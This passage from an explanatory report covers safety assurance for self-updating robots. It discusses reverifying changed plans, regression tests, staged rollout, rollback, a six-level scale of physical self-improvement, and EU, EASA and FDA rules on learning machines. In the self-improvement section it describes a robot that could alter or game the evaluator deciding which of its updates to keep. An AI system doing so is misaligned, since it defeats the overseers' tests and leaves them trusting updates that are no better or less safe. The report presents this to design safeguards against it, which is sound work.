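| Redirect a condition so that the agent stays where it is, or takes another transition that already existed | Still holds | Check again |
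| Add a transition, or widen the condition for taking one | Check again | Check again |

The first row is true because removing a transition adds no new sequences of actions. If every sequence that was possible before had the property, every remaining sequence has it too. Redirecting a condition cannot take the agent anywhere new, but it may leave the agent waiting forever for something that used to happen.

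The same is true of the carriage's gain cap. Suppose an update lowers the cap from 10 to 8, so the gain stops rising at 8. The carriage remains stable, because the original calculation covered every gain below 15.7. But with the belt at 1 m/s, it now settles 12.5 cm from its target instead of 10 cm, so any claim in the safety case that it eventually comes within 10 cm needs checking again.

When a change does need checking, Gordon's methods recheck only the parts of the plan that it could have affected. In her experiments, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan, which makes checking during operation plausible for small plans. Groups of robots are harder to check because each added robot multiplies the number of combined states.

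Gordon notes that a learner that removes transitions from a plan must separately confirm that the plan still allows the agent to do something. A plan that allows nothing satisfies every "never" property, but a machine heading for a wall at 2 m/s keeps moving even when its software has no permitted command. Software that learns to forbid more actions should therefore never be able to forbid the fallback.

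Her results also do not apply directly to neural networks, because changing one weight can alter a network's response in thousands of situations, allowing some new actions and removing others. The results are most useful for the rules and limits around a network. Zhou and colleagues point to a related method by Fulton and Platzer (2019), which revises a model, its control logic and the proof together, then discards models that the machine's behaviour contradicts. Its guarantee holds only if at least one accurate model remains among the candidates.

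### Testing each version before it spreads

For most learned updates, engineers have to rely partly on tests. A *regression test* repeats tasks that the old version passed, to check that the new version can still do them. If 1% of a robot's nightly updates introduce a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 97%. If regression tests catch nine out of ten of these faults, the chance that at least one gets through in a year falls to 31%, which is still far too high for a robot near people.

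The tests have to measure safety directly. Zhou and colleagues cite simulations by Coursey and colleagues (2026) in which methods that stopped a robot from forgetting its tasks did not reliably preserve its safety. They also recommend checking whether old test results are still correct. A speed that was safe on new tyres may be unsafe on worn ones, but it would still pass a regression test based on the old result.

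Updating one component can also make another fail, even if the other is unchanged. A failure detector may read features from inside the robot's network, and retraining the network changes what those features mean. The new version may also enter situations that the backup controller was never designed to recover from. Zhou and colleagues therefore want engineers to test the policy, monitor and backup controller together after an update. They warn against raising an alarm's threshold just to reduce interventions.

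Releasing each version in stages limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Suppose a new version fails on average once every 100 hours. If ten robots run it behind a fence for a day, they collect 240 hours and have a 91% chance of at least one failure. If 1,000 robots receive it at once, they have about ten failures in the first hour. If the ten robots have no failures, 100 robots could then run the version for 30 hours, adding 3,000 hours of evidence.

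This works only if all the robots run the same version. If each robot learns separately, a fleet of 100 has 100 versions, and none gets more than 24 hours. To get usable evidence, a fleet owner can collect every robot's experience, train one new version from it, and install it on all of them.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring an old policy cannot repair a broken part or undo a change in friction, so the old version may no longer suit the machine. Rollback also has to cover more than the policy. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot's retained state as its learned weights, the surrounding code and memory, its method of improving, and its stored experience. If engineers restore only the weights, the robot may relearn the same fault from the same data the next night.

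### Robots that also change how they learn

The 3% estimate from the 100 clean days assumed a fixed process for producing updates. In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues discuss robots that would change that process too. They call the full version *physical recursive self-improvement*, in which physical experience leads a robot to change both its abilities and its method of improving them, and each revision of the method leads to larger gains than the one before.

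Their scale has six levels.

| Level | What the robot changes and keeps by itself | Where it gets better |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. It adjusts only within a run, or people are needed to make the changes | No lasting gain of its own |
| L1 | What it uses to perform tasks, such as its policy or skills | The same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves, such as its training method | The same task |
| L3 | What it uses to perform tasks | Other tasks |
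| L4 | Also how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | Other tasks, with independent evidence that each new way of improving beats the last |

Zhou and colleagues define a different task as one that needs different skills or the same skills in a new order. Picking up a cup from a table and picking it up from the top of a cabinet count as the same task. Taking it out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door.

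The levels measure self-improvement, not danger. The X-15's MH-96 would be L0 by these definitions because it kept nothing from one flight to the next, yet an L1 robot that only learns to fold towels could be much safer. Moving from L1 to L2, or from L3 to L4, changes how much an inspector can infer from past updates.

From L2 upwards, a robot may be able to change the test that decides which updates it keeps. If each test judged its own replacement, the tests could gradually become easier to pass without the robot getting any better. Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator, consisting of a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the robot's improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. The procedure must also be unable to change the safety rules.

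Isolating the evaluator does not fully protect it, because the robot can still learn from the scores it receives. If the robot keeps submitting updates, a worthless one will eventually pass by luck, just as a planner that keeps proposing actions will eventually get an unsafe one past a faulty check. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh tests or a statistical correction when earlier scores have influenced later updates.

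They also separate the decision to keep an update from the decision to let the machine use it near people. A higher score on the evaluator can justify keeping an update, but permission to operate requires evidence about the actual hardware in the conditions where it will work. Their definition of self-improvement includes experience from a physics simulator, but they do not accept simulation alone as evidence that a robot is safe.

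Risk also adds up over generations. If the chance of a physical violation in round k is at most δ_k, the chance of at least one in K rounds is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

Suppose the owner of a robot that updates nightly wants this sum to stay below 1% for a year. Each day may then contribute at most 0.0027%, or about one violation per 900,000 hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 2.6 million failure-free hours, or about 300 years, for every version. Most of the evidence would have to come from something that stays fixed across updates, such as a verified check.

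The sum also has to include resets, recoveries and trials of updates that the robot later rejects, because people can be hurt during those too. Zhou and colleagues want each generation's records to link the software version to the conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment. Engineers could then work out which assumptions an update has broken and repeat only the affected tests. This is still a research proposal, but Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend giving specifications version numbers and revising them along with the model.

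No system in the survey has yet been shown to meet the full definition. Zhou and colleagues examined how seven systems had been tested and found that only two of the tests established anything about performance on different tasks. They also found no benchmark that evaluates all the parts of physical self-improvement together. These findings cover only published evidence, and a company could have gone further without publishing it. For now, an inspector is much more likely to encounter a robot that retrains its policy by a fixed method than one that redesigns the method.

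### The EU's rules for machines that evolve

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive that has governed machine safety since 2009. It covers most industrial robots but excludes aircraft, most road vehicles, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The last exception would cover many of the experimental robots described earlier.

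The regulation allows machines to learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's "intended evolution" over its lifetime. The control system must then meet several conditions:

- The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act outside its defined task and movement space.
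- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must last a year. Logs of uploaded safety software must last five years.

For an adaptive controller, the first two conditions amount to verified limits on the parameters and on the motion. A cap on the carriage's gain would address the first condition, and a fixed check that keeps the carriage within a marked area would address the second. The regulation does not set a maximum failure rate or require a particular kind of proof.

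Approval is stricter when the learning part performs a safety function. The highest-risk category includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and the corresponding parts that manufacturers build into their machines. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that an independent assessor, called a *notified body*, must examine these parts. This gives designers a reason to keep learning out of the safety component. Based on the regulation's wording, a learning controller behind a fixed check would normally avoid this category if the check performs the safety function without the controller's help. A check that learns how well the brakes work could fall into the category.

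The regulation also covers changes after sale. A *substantial modification* is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. According to the recitals of the European Union's adopted text, whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. A nightly update that the manufacturer planned for is not a substantial modification, so its safety depends on the original risk assessment. The rules assume that a person knows a modification has taken place, so they suit retrofits better than machines that change themselves.

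The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) interprets it to include networks whose training ended before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. Under this reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need the stricter approval, and Intertek, which sells testing, would benefit. The narrower reading, that the behaviour must keep changing in use, fits the ordinary meaning better. It also fits the recitals, which describe machinery that can learn to perform new actions.

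Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide. One covers only the points in the control systems section on resisting outside interference and logging software versions. The editors had not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding. A manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety component should probably ask a notified body now instead of relying on the narrower reading.

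The rules will change again. In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act so that machinery no longer falls under the Act's full requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. For high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, the AI Act requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Commission will have to decide how to apply that requirement to a robot that trains on its own movements.

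### Aircraft software stays frozen

European civil aviation has taken the opposite approach to learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but excludes models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA opened for comment its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, which builds on that work.

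The position rules out changing an aircraft's model during flight, but aircraft can still benefit from experience. An airline can record data in flight, the developer can train a new model on the ground, and the regulator can treat the new model as a change to the aircraft's design.

It is less clear how this applies to a controller that adapts a few gains by a fixed rule. Its code never changes, and many engineers would not call it machine learning. An applicant would still have to show that the aircraft is safe at every gain the rule can reach. The X-15, the VISTA and NASA's Moon rocket are not precedents, because all three flew in government programmes outside civil certification.

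The July 2026 amendment also affects aviation. When the Commission writes rules for AI safety components under seven articles of the aviation law, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The amendment does not authorise learning in flight, and the aviation authorities keep their existing role in approving aircraft.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for aircraft, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning (SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324). Its drafts describe how to specify, train and verify a model offline, and also assume that the model stays fixed in service. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and EASA's proposal was also still changing, so anyone planning a certification will need to check the current edition of each.

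### Medical devices with changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, and changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

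An automated insulin pump is one example of how this could work. It measures glucose, predicts where the level is heading and delivers insulin. Like a command to an actuator, a dose cannot be taken back, and it keeps lowering glucose for several hours. The table uses an invented plan to illustrate the three parts the FDA asks for in such a plan.

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for an insulin pump |
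|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining may change the weights of the glucose predictor. It may not change the maximum dose or the rule that suspends insulin when glucose is low |
| Modification protocol | Which data to train on, which recordings to keep for testing, how accurate the new version must be, and how to release or withdraw it |
| Impact assessment | How the change could cause an overdose or a missed dose, and how the fixed limits reduce each risk |

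The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA wants them to be few, specific and testable. The guidance covers both updates that software makes automatically and those that engineers release, and it allows changes to differ from one device to another. A manufacturer that wanted to use the pump for a new group of patients, or to skip a test in the protocol, would generally have to apply again.

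Some pumps adapt without such a plan. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that person. The FDA reviewed this adaptation as part of the device, so the rule for adjusting doses stays fixed. A predetermined plan becomes relevant when the manufacturer wants to change that rule.

Medical devices also show why a large fleet cannot supply every kind of evidence quickly. If 10,000 insulin pumps receive an update, they accumulate 3,000 hours of use in 18 minutes. But a harmful dose delivered in the first minute might not cause dangerously low glucose until an hour or two later. The manufacturer has to wait long enough for the slowest harm it is looking for to appear, however many hours of use the pumps have accumulated.

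### What a designer can plan for

| Rules | Can learned software change in use? | Main bounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Foreseen by the manufacturer, unable to create a hazard, within a defined task and space | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EASA's position | No | Each new model needs approval as a design change | Concept paper in 2024, proposed rules in November 2025 |
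| SAE and EUROCAE standard | No, in its drafts | Developers train and verify each version offline | Draft in 2025 |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, with an authorised plan | Listed changes, agreed tests, same intended use | In use, with final guidance since December 2024 |

The FDA's format would also suit a factory robot. The Machinery Regulation does not require a change control plan, but a manufacturer has to show which changes it foresaw and why they cannot create a hazard. A document listing the permitted changes, the tests for each and the conditions for rollback would provide much of this evidence and give a notified body something definite to examine.

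Under any of these rules, updating less often makes it easier to gather enough evidence about each version. A robot that collects experience every day but installs a new version every three months runs each version for almost 2,200 hours. Two robots with the same software would together pass 3,000 hours about a month before the next version arrived.
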